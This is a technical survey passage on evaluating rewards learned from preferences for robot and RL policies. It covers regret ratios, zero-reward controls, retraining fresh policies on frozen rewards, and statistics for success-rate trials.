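A second reference point solves this problem. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, compared the return lost by using the learned reward with the return lost by acting at random:

$$\text{oracle regret ratio} = \frac{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Each J is the average true return of the oracle-trained policy, the policy trained on the learned reward, or a random policy. The ratio is 0 if the learned reward works as well as the oracle, 1 if it works no better than random actions, and negative if it works better than the oracle. If the three returns are −100, −130 and −400, the oracle regret ratio is 30/300 = 0.10, whereas the normalised return is −130/−100 = 1.3, which is meaningless. Multiplying all the returns by the same positive number, or adding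 the same amount to each, does not change the oracle regret ratio.

Bewley and colleagues used it on three simulated tasks for a fast jet: joining another aircraft's flight path, chasing an aircraft that moves erratically, and approaching a runway. A simulated teacher answered 1,000 comparisons between flights. The researchers fitted two kinds of reward model to the answers, neural networks and reward trees. A reward tree uses readable rules about quantities such as distance and altitude to sort each moment of a flight into a group with its own reward.

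Their pilot program uses a model of the aircraft's motion to simulate possible sequences of actions ten steps ahead, then picks the one with the highest reward. The motion model was trained beforehand on random flights and stayed fixed, so the researchers could compare rewards without changing how the program predicted the aircraft's motion. The table gives the median oracle regret ratio over ten runs.

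| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree grown to order more pairs correctly | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree grown to reduce variance within groups | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

On Follow and Land, the first kind of tree predicted the teacher's choices more accurately than the neural network did, but policies trained on its reward lost more true return. Someone choosing between the two models by prediction accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

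A difference in the ratio may also be too small to matter in practice. On Follow, Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights from the best run with each model, and the flights from this tree and from the network looked almost identical.

The ratio also depends on how badly a random policy does. The oracle for Chase subtracts 100 points for every step below a safe altitude. If a random policy scores 2,000 points below the oracle-trained policy because the jet keeps dropping too low, and a policy trained on the learned reward scores 60 points below it, the ratio is only 0.03, even if those 60 points are the difference between a smooth pursuit and a clumsy one.

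### Why a random policy may be too low a reference

The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The software labels every recorded step with the learned reward and trains the policy on the labelled data. If the recordings already show good behaviour, a policy can do well by copying them, whatever the labels are.

Suppose a policy trained on a learned reward succeeds in 68% of attempts and the oracle-trained policy in 80%. A third policy, trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero, succeeds in 65%, and a random policy never succeeds. On a scale where the oracle-trained policy scores 100%, the learned reward scores 85% if the random policy is the zero point, but only 20% if the policy trained on zero rewards is.

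| Lower reference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 / 80 | 0.85 |
| Random policy, 0% | (68 − 0) / (80 − 0) | 0.85 |
| Zero-reward policy, 65% | (68 − 65) / (80 − 65) | 0.20 |

The first two results suggest that the learned reward is nearly as good as the oracle. But the recordings and the algorithm account for 65 of the 68 points. The oracle reward adds 15 points to that and the learned reward adds 3, so the learned reward provides only a fifth of the available gain:

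$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{zero}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{zero}}}$$

A small denominator makes this share sensitive to error. If the measured success rate were 71% instead of 68%, the share would double to 0.40. When the oracle and zero-reward policies are only a few points apart, the task is a poor test of any reward, and choosing another task is better than reporting the share.

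### How common the problem is

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained policies on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark. They did this with the true reward, with zero reward, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. The algorithm for their main results, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. With zero reward, all the weights are equal, so the algorithm imitates the data.

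Their measure of how much the true reward matters is the degradation:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\left(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0\right)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}} \times 100\%$$

J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest returns among the zero-reward, average-reward and random policies. On a maze dataset, the policy trained on the true reward scored 104.4, compared with 56.5 for the average reward, 55.0 for zero reward and 49.5 for random actions. The degradation is therefore (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. The degradation was zero on six of the 17 datasets, which means that at least one of the uninformative alternatives did as well as the true reward. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more for their main tests of reward learning.

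They also fitted rewards to simulated comparisons and scored the policies trained on those rewards, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. The second column of the next table gives the score of the better of the zero-reward and average-reward policies.

| Dataset | Uninformative reward | Learned reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 93.5 | 87% |
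| Medium maze | −11 | 86.4 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 97 | 103.0 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium quality | 104 | 93.6 | 0% |

The learned rewards for the small maze and for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, have almost the same score. On the maze, the reward learned from 10 comparisons between recordings gave the policy most of the improvement that the true reward could have given, but the Hopper policy would have done better with an uninformative reward.

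With a suitable dataset, the same comparison works for real human judgements. Six people gave preferences for reaching a goal in the medium maze, and the best method of choosing their questions led to a score of 122.6. The true reward led to 134.6 and zero reward to 34.5, so the human preferences provided 88% of the true reward's gain over zero reward.

### How a wrong reward can produce a good policy

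Policies trained on uninformative rewards sometimes do better than the behaviour they learned from, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) traced this improvement to two causes that work together.

The first cause is that many offline algorithms treat anything outside the recordings as bad, because the policy can't try unfamiliar actions. The policy therefore learns to stay in situations from which it can keep following recorded behaviour. The second cause is a bias in the data. Recordings of a walking robot usually stop when it falls, so the longest ones show the best walking. A policy that stays where it can keep following the recordings therefore also avoids falling, even if its reward is zero everywhere.

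Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A cautious offline algorithm found the key with zero rewards, with random rewards, and even with the true rewards reversed, while a policy that only copied the recordings failed.

They then trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, using the true reward and the same three wrong ones. The robot arm tests covered 15 Meta-World tasks. For each task, they recorded 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added, then tested the policies on new goal positions. With the wrong rewards, the two algorithms with the strongest theoretical guarantees of caution generally matched or beat imitation, and clearly beat it on some tasks, including pushing an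 object and inserting a peg.

A high success rate on such data is therefore weak evidence for a learned reward. But wrong rewards don't always work this well. CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the datasets for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Wrong rewards also did worse than the true reward on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, because a policy could stay within the data and behave either well or badly. On HalfCheetah, all recordings have the same length, so surviving longer doesn't indicate better behaviour, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

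Li and colleagues recommend training with all three wrong rewards and estimating the bias of the data from the worst result:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\right)}$$

J* approximates the best possible return, and J_random here comes from a policy trained on random rewards, not from random actions. The estimate is 10 if the worst of the three policies reaches 90% of the best return, and 1 if that policy earns nothing. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset, so a different algorithm needs new controls.

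Training with zero reward shows what the policy learns without guidance, and training with random reward shows whether it can ignore noise. Of the wrong rewards, the reversed one is the hardest test because it favours bad behaviour. If a policy still does well with it, the reward has very little influence on the result.

### Data on which the reward matters

Choi and colleagues built new datasets with these controls in mind. For eight Meta-World tasks, they trained policies online with the true reward and saved every attempt until about half were succeeding, though the exact rate varied by task. The datasets therefore contain a broad mix of failures and successes. No policy trained on these eight datasets with the reversed reward averaged more than 2.4% success.

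They then compared reward models fitted to 500 simulated answers. The plain model learned from separate pairs of clips. LiRE, the method the paper introduces, places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with a few clips already there, and then derives many more pairs from the list. These are average success rates over six runs:

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Plain model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
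| Open a drawer | 100.0% | 25.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Pull a lever | 98.5% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 95.7% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| Press a button from above | 88.3% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 79.1% |

On the sweeping task, the plain model raised success by only 0.1 percentage points over the zero-reward control. Its success rate was still 31% of the oracle-trained policy's, so this ratio alone makes the reward look more useful than it was. LiRE reached 62% of the oracle-trained policy's success rate on the same task and provided 45% of the available gain, measured from the control to the oracle-trained policy.

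A small share doesn't prove that the human answers contained too little information. Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of answers but trained the reward networks for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. The plain model's success rate rose from 24.8% to 36.0% on sweeping, and from 0.1% to 25.4% on the button behind the wall. Much of the original gap on the button task therefore came from training the reward model too briefly.

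### Unequal rewards, similar policies

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty in a reward model, which the software uses to choose informative questions. They trained policies on 12 D4RL datasets with the learned rewards and, as references, with the true reward and zero reward.

The reward models differed clearly on held-out comparisons. In one test, the new method had an average log-likelihood of −0.22, meaning it typically assigned a probability of about 80% to the teacher's actual answer. An ensemble of networks scored −0.52, or about 60%. A third method, dropout, scored −0.77, worse than the −0.69 for guessing. Yet across the 12 datasets, the policies trained with each of the five methods reached similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of the oracle-trained policies.

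For most of the datasets, this result is more likely to mean that the less accurate rewards were already good enough for the offline algorithm than that performance depended mainly on the recordings. On those datasets, the policies trained on the true reward performed best and those trained on zero reward performed worst, so the reward did affect the outcome. Without the zero-reward control, either explanation would be possible. An average over all 12 datasets would mix these cases with any in which the reward hardly mattered, so it is better to calculate the share of the gain for each dataset before averaging.

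### When the learned reward beats the oracle

In the task with the button behind the wall, LiRE's policies succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for oracle-trained policies. LiRE did better because its learned reward was easier for the algorithm to use. The learned reward can't be more accurate than the oracle reward, since the simulated teacher based its answers on the oracle reward.

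LiRE's formula for predicting choices makes large rewards stand out more. Choi and colleagues explain that the effect is like replacing each reward with its exponential, so rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. This gives the policy a stronger incentive to choose excellent behaviour over good behaviour. The formula probably explains much of the result, because LiRE with the usual exponential formula reached only 1.3% on the same task.

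The negative ratio on the aircraft's Chase task may have a similar cause. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the aircraft towards the goal better than the oracle reward did. Their program plans only ten steps ahead in flights of 20 steps, so a reward that gives credit early for a useful manoeuvre could lead to better plans. However, the median advantage was only 3% of the gap between the oracle and random flying, so it may also be partly due to chance.

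A ratio above 1 can also occur because the reference policy performs poorly. On one of Shin and colleagues' kitchen datasets, a policy trained on a learned reward scored 159 on a scale where the policy trained on the true reward scores 100. But the reference policy's raw score was only about 0.3, so the raw improvement was roughly 0.2.

Learned rewards have a larger advantage when the oracle is sparse, giving 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that almost succeeds then receives the same reward as one that never moved. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish past successes from past failures, then rewards the policy for visiting situations typical of the successes. Policies improved significantly faster than with the sparse reward, in simulation and on real robots, and the paper proves that the added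 reward doesn't change which policy is best. The classifier learns from success labels instead of preferences, but a reward fitted to preferences can help in the same way.

When a reward mainly affects how fast a policy learns, the gap depends on when the evaluator measures it. *WoVR* (2026) compares two learned rewards, one from a small network that predicts only success and one from a much larger vision-language model that scores progress. Policies improved faster at first with the progress reward but reached similar final performance with both. Generating attempts also took about three times as long with the larger model. The progress reward could therefore look better early in training if policies are compared after equal numbers of attempts, but might not if they are compared after equal computing time.

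A dense learned reward can also have a small gap because its extra guidance makes up for its errors. In simulations for RoboReward, Lee and colleagues compared learned rewards with the simulator's success signal. A reward that scored progress from 1 to 5 worked nearly as well as the success signal, while one that predicted only success or failure did significantly worse. The progress reward gives partial credit for failed attempts, which the success signal doesn't, so its small gap isn't evidence that its scores were nearly perfect. A policy trained on the simulator's progress scores would be a fairer reference for judging how accurate the learned scores are.

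For a dense learned reward, the evaluator should use both a sparse and a dense oracle where possible. Comparison with the sparse oracle shows whether the learned reward is a practical improvement on the signal the robot would otherwise receive, while comparison with the dense one shows how much the learned reward's errors reduce the policy's performance. Both comparisons should include learning curves, because a single score can't distinguish faster learning from a better final policy.

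### Fine-tuned policies and real robots

When a policy already works to some extent before training, its starting performance is the natural lower reference. In the first drawer experiment, success rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with Robometer's reward and to 31.1% with the simulator's completion signal. The ratio of the final rates is 0.88, but Robometer's reward produced only 73% of the gain achieved with the completion signal. Neither figure reflects the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

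If training combines the learned reward with a success signal, the policy may improve from the success signal alone, so its starting performance is too low a reference. The right control is a policy trained on the success signal without the learned reward. Nie and colleagues included this control in their LIBERO experiments, and could not otherwise have known that adding one of their learned rewards lowered performance.

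Real robots usually have no oracle reward, so the closest substitute is a person who watches each training attempt and provides the reward. Lee and colleagues compared against human rewards when they tested the larger RoboReward model, which has 8 billion parameters, on a real robot. Policies trained with this model's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's general robotics model, and their success rate was substantially closer to that of policies trained with human rewards.

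Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts before training, 65% after training on a learned reward and 80% after training on human rewards. The learned reward raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, which is 75% of the 60-point gain from human rewards. This percentage measures how well the learned reward replaces a person during training, which is often what matters in practice because the learned reward is meant to remove the need to pay someone to watch every attempt.

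Human rewards are a less exact reference than a simulator's, because people make mistakes and may see details in the room that the reward model's camera misses. If the person marks only success or failure while the model gives partial credit, the comparison also has the same weakness as one with a sparse oracle. Asking the person to score on the model's scale removes that difference.

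## Freezing the reward and training a fresh policy

A policy can do well even if the reward it trained with is bad. In joint training, the policy learns from a sequence of rewards, and only the last one remains. Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up a cup in rounds 1 to 10 and to put it in a box in rounds 11 to 20. The reward from round 20 only has to improve a policy that can already pick up the cup. It may give a high score for waving the arm in a far corner of the table, but the policy no longer moves the arm there, so the policy's success rate doesn't reveal the error.

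A new policy has none of these habits. It starts with clumsy behaviour that the original policy no longer shows, and it has to learn the whole task from the final reward.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the reward model after the last feedback round, along with any scaling of its outputs.
2. Create several new policies, each with a different random start. They shouldn't inherit network weights or stored transitions from joint training.
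3. Train each one on the frozen reward, at first with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps as the original policy.
4. Score the original and fresh policies with the same oracle reward or success test, from the same starting positions.
5. Score the same attempts with the frozen reward as well.

The last step repeats the earlier check for telling a bad reward from a failed optimiser, but compares the failed fresh policy with a successful original policy instead of an oracle-trained one. If the fresh policy has the higher learned return, the reward is at fault. If the original policy has the higher learned return, training a policy from scratch on the oracle reward can show whether the algorithm was able to learn the task at all.

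### Loopholes in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on nine video games. They froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with their reward, although a finished reward might be expected to make learning easier.

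In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the true game score collapsed. During joint training, a judge can reject such behaviour as soon as it becomes common, and the next update corrects the reward model. A frozen reward gets no such corrections, and Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the feedback.

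### More training led to worse fresh policies

The most detailed study of the problem is *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, January 2023). It used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, so it practised for about 20,000 steps between rounds with the shortest training and 160,000 with the longest.

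For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five fresh policies on each final reward. A larger budget raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the fresh policies. Choosing the budget by the original policy's return would therefore have selected the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. With 8 million steps, the original policy runs well after only a few rounds, so nearly all later clips show good running. In the example they plotted, these clips clustered at high true rewards, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered the range much more evenly. A reward model fitted to the 8-million-step clips learns to distinguish good running from very good running, but it has few examples of the change from stumbling to running, which a fresh policy has to learn first.

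This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A longer budget changes the original policy as well as the clips, and the researchers didn't test the clips separately. They could have done so by keeping the 8-million-step budget and taking a fixed share of the comparisons from early attempts.

The effect also didn't appear in a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal, where longer training didn't noticeably harm the fresh policies and they did slightly better than the originals. The learned rewards remained useful for training even though they became less accurate after 400,000 steps, when their EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow.

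### Five networks instead of one

In another experiment, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five. Each network in the ensemble trained on a different random resample of the preference comparisons, and the ensemble's reward was the average of the networks' rescaled outputs. The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room.

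Over 20 runs, the original policies did about equally well with a single network or an ensemble. When fresh policies were trained with the single network, some got much higher returns than the original policy, but almost as many got much lower returns, near zero. With the ensemble, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original.

The original policies spent most of their time in the inner room, so the comparisons included little information about the outer room. A neural network still assigns a reward to every cell there, and a few of these rewards can be higher than the reward for staying inside. The researchers calculated each fresh policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training it by trial and error. The policy could therefore head for a mistakenly high reward anywhere in the grid, even one that a policy trained by trial and error might never find.

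Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different errors where they have no data. Suppose staying inside has a learned reward of 1, and a network gives each of ten unexplored areas a random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that at least one area scores above 1 is about 21%. If five networks make independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5 = 0.22, and the chance falls below 0.01%. In practice the benefit is smaller, because networks trained on overlapping data share some errors.

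McKinney and colleagues used only one network on HalfCheetah, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures there. An ensemble makes extreme false rewards less likely, but it can't supply missing comparisons between stumbling and running.

### Fresh policies that beat the original

Metcalf and colleagues ran the test on simulated walking robots in an appendix to their 2024 paper on REED, the method that also trains the reward network to predict what happens next. They froze rewards learned with and without REED and trained policies on them from scratch. They then compared these policies with the ones trained alongside the rewards and with policies trained on the true reward.

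On Walker, the fresh policies usually did slightly worse than the jointly trained ones. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards had overfitted to the behaviour they were trained on. These rewards already used an ensemble of three networks, so an ensemble doesn't always remove the gap.

On Quadruped, fresh policies trained on REED's reward matched the jointly trained ones at 200 comparisons and beat them when there were more. They also learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. A fresh policy has an advantage over a jointly trained one because it learns from the finished reward throughout and doesn't have to unlearn mistakes picked up from earlier versions. Without REED, fresh policies did worse than the jointly trained ones, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons.

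The test also helps to explain why REED works. Fresh policies did better with REED's frozen rewards than with the others, so its final rewards must have been better. REED's rewards also change less between updates when there are few comparisons, but that can't explain this result because frozen rewards don't change.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeated the test because of McKinney and colleagues' results. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed, human-written reward. With three random seeds per task, new policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal at controlling traffic, giving insulin to a simulated patient and setting pandemic restrictions.

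The researchers then kept training for longer than they had while repairing the reward. The pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This precaution is sensible but doesn't fix the reward, and a more efficient algorithm might find the same error in fewer steps. None of the tasks involves a robot. The repaired rewards also started from hand-written ones, which may score unfamiliar behaviour more sensibly than a reward learned entirely from preferences.

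Projects that use a finished video-language reward have no original policy, so any policy trained on that reward from random initial behaviour counts as fresh. *SOLE-R1* ran such a test on 40 tasks, with three seeds per task in simulation and one on a real robot. The policies had two camera views and the robot's readings of its own position, but no demonstrations or success labels. SOLE-R1's own reward worked on more than half of the tasks. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND each led to success rates above 40% on only a few Meta-World tasks and close to zero elsewhere.

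Robometer has worked far better with policies that could already do part of the task, and much recent work on real robots starts from such policies. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used an algorithm that only steers a pretrained policy, so the robot could do only what that policy could already produce. Lee and colleagues trained on a real arm for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. That can be as few as 86 attempts, probably far too few for a random policy to learn either of their tasks. These experiments show whether a reward can improve a working policy, which is often what a robotics team needs to know, but they don't show whether a policy can learn the task from scratch with that reward.

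A good starting policy can also hide differences between rewards for a while. *DrS* (2024), which learns rewards for tasks with several stages, tested them mainly by training policies from scratch, but also used them to fine-tune a policy left over from reward learning. The fine-tuned policies improved quickly at first, whichever reward they used, because they started from a good policy.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) compared three rewards for training a real robot to put a lid on a pot. One was a manually defined success test, and the other two came from a vision-language model, one using its ordinary prompt and the other a prompt improved with demonstrations. Over three seeds, policies trained with the improved prompt succeeded about as often as those trained with the success test. The ordinary prompt often produced false positives, and policies trained with it were substantially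 weaker. The training algorithm, RLPD, can learn from earlier recordings, so this is a less strict test than starting from random behaviour with no data.

### Reading the results

| Original policy | Fresh policies | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | the reward can teach the task from scratch with this algorithm and training length | count failure types, then test any new algorithm or robot |
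| Good | Poor | the final reward is wrong, or gives too little guidance, for behaviour that the original policy no longer shows | keep the original policy, but don't reuse the reward until it is repaired |
| Poor | Good | earlier versions of the reward held the original policy back, or it had an unlucky start | use a fresh policy |
| Poor | Poor | the reward, the algorithm or the training length is at fault | train a policy from scratch on the oracle reward |

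If some fresh policies succeed and others fail on the same frozen reward, averaging their results hides the most useful information, which is how much they differ. In the two-room grid, an average would have combined fresh policies that beat the original with others that earned almost nothing. The evaluator should report each policy's result and watch the worst ones attempt the task.

Those attempts can also help repair the reward. Kim and colleagues train a policy on their current reward, add its imperfect attempts to the reward model's training data, update the reward and repeat. When the reward is learned from preferences, people can compare the failed policies' attempts with good ones. The repaired reward should then be tested by training new policies, because the old ones supplied its training data.

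### When the test is worth running

A team can skip the test if it will use only the finished policy, on the same robot and in the same setting, and won't train it further. McKinney and colleagues accept this, though they would then call the method a way of learning a policy rather than a reward. The finished policy still has to pass success and failure checks.

The test matters when someone plans to reuse the reward. A new algorithm or a larger policy network may exploit errors in the reward that the original did not. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger policy networks sometimes earned more of a flawed hand-written reward but less true return. The fresh policies should therefore use the original algorithm and network as well as those planned for the later project.

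A new robot moves differently and looks different on camera, so a reward that worked with the old robot needs to be tested again with the new one. Kim and colleagues' reward, learned from segmented demonstrations, did train policies for a robot body that was not in its training data. But a reward that takes joint angles as input may not even accept data from an arm with a different number of joints. A new room or object layout also needs its own test, since a reward that leads to good paths in one scene can fail in another.

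Continuing to train the original policy on the frozen reward is less demanding than starting again, but it is still risky. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model after initial training and let the policy continue training, with ten seeds per task. True performance matched an oracle-trained policy's on five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, but collapsed on one of the others. A team that plans to keep training a robot after the last human comparison should therefore keep measuring its true success.

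## Deciding how many trials and training runs are enough

Policies trained on the same frozen reward can succeed at very different rates, and even a single policy rarely gets the same score twice. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how much a single policy's score varies, using a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Two tests of the same trained network, each with ten attempts and the same object positions, differed by 2 successes on average. Chance alone would produce about that difference, since two sets of ten coin flips differ by 1.8 heads on average. These policies copied demonstrations instead of learning from a reward, but tests of any robot policy are noisy in the same way.

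### Three sources of variation

A measured success rate depends on three kinds of chance:

- **Trials.** The same policy succeeds in one attempt and fails in the next, because the objects start in different places or the policy's own actions are partly random.
- **Training runs.** Two policies trained on the same reward from different random starts learn different behaviour.
- **Fitted rewards.** Fitting the reward again, with new random weights or a new set of human answers, gives a different reward.

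Suppose an evaluator fits R rewards, trains S policies on each and tests every policy N times. The variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reward}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{RS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trial}}}{RSN}$$

More trials reduce only the last term. The next table assumes an average success rate of 60% and standard deviations of 8 percentage points between fitted rewards and 10 percentage points between training runs. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

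| Fitted rewards | Runs per reward | Trials per policy | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 16.9 points |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 13.7 points |
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12.9 points |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 10.4 points |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 7.5 points |

With these figures, 100 trials spread over five rewards give a better estimate than 2,000 trials of one policy. The spreads are invented, but whatever their size, extra trials of one policy can't reduce the first two terms.

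The steps an evaluator needs to repeat depend on the claim. A team that will install one particular policy needs only trials of that policy. To recommend a finished reward model such as Robometer, an evaluator needs several policy training runs that use it but doesn't have to refit it. To recommend a method for learning rewards, the evaluator also needs to fit new reward models, ideally with new human answers.

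In joint training, every run fits a new reward and trains a new policy, so the ten runs that Lee and colleagues report for each B-Pref result mix variation from both steps. McKinney and colleagues fitted ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of variation.

Even careful robot studies often account for randomness in the trials but not in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, tested each policy 50 times per task on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation. The paper warns that its uncertainty intervals "do not capture the randomness from the training process".

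### An interval for one success rate

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates. For a measured rate p̂ in n independent trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, p̂ is 0.7 and the interval runs from 48% to 85%. With 7 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 40% to 89%. Schaffer and colleagues report an interval of 42.3% to 68.8% for their industrial arm's 28 successes in 50 trials.

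The simpler formula, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition and no confidence intervals. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), Abbas, Jain and colleagues tested 281 policies for gripping a network cable and plugging it in, and often stopped testing a policy after two or three trials if it was clearly failing. Stopping early saves time, but when a policy fails three out of three trials, the confidence interval for its success rate still reaches up to 56%.

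### Comparing two rewards

In the real-robot tests by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, the weakest of the four adapted rewards led to 60.0% success and the strongest to 73.3%, each over 60 trials. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.600 \times 0.400}{60} + \frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{60}} = 0.085$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 17 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 30 points, although the measured difference was 13.3. The ranking of the adapted rewards is therefore unsettled. The evidence that adaptation helps is stronger, because even the weakest adapted reward beat the original Robometer's 40% success rate by 20 points, with a margin of about 18.

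This calculation treats the 60 trials as one pool, which slightly overstates the noise, because each task had exactly 20 trials and the tasks differ in difficulty. If the success rates on the three tasks were 90%, 60% and 30% with one reward and 100%, 70% and 50% with the other, the margin would be about 15 points, still larger than the gap.

Variation between training runs and fitted rewards would widen the margin. The published settings list a single seed for policy training. The researchers fitted rewards with three seeds, but for each source of failure data they used only the reward whose seed and amount of data had done best on held-out rollouts. The result therefore compares one policy per task for each selected reward, and a typical reward fitted to data from the same source might do worse.

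A standard formula estimates how many trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 60.0% success rate from 73.3% takes about 190 trials per policy. Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 78, and 60% from 70% takes about 350. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, so a real-robot study with 20 trials per policy can detect only large differences.

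### Blind, randomised and matched trials

More trials don't help if the conditions favour one policy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran blind trials in random order and gave every policy the same starting positions.

Blinding matters because people make judgement calls, such as whether a cup was properly stacked or when to abandon an attempt. Cowling checked for scoring mistakes by comparing the operator's score sheet with the recordings.

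Running trials in random order prevents slow changes in the room or the robot from affecting only one policy. Cowling tested one type of policy from 23 to 25 September and another from 28 September to 1 October, so anything that changed between those dates could have influenced the comparison. A light reading at six points during every block of trials lets readers check whether the lighting changed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the experimental conditions and describing how the policies fail.

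Testing two policies from the same starting positions prevents one from getting easier layouts. It also makes the comparison more sensitive if the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose two policies face the same 20 layouts. Both succeed on 10, both fail on 4, and only policy A succeeds on the other 6, so the success rates are 80% and 50%. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the matching, gives a p-value of 0.10, the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equally good. A paired test uses only the six layouts where the results differ. If the policies were equally good, each of those layouts would be equally likely to favour either policy, and the probability that all six favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03.

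### Stopping early without inflating the error rate

Running 20 trials, checking the result and adding more if it is unclear raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another opportunity for a random difference to appear significant. When there is no real difference, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will still find one about 14% of the time.

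*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets an evaluator compare two policies after every trial. The evaluator first fixes a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate, say 5%. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the planned trials and computes in advance which pairs of success counts would be rare enough at each point if the policies were equally good. Testing stops when the counts match one of those pairs.

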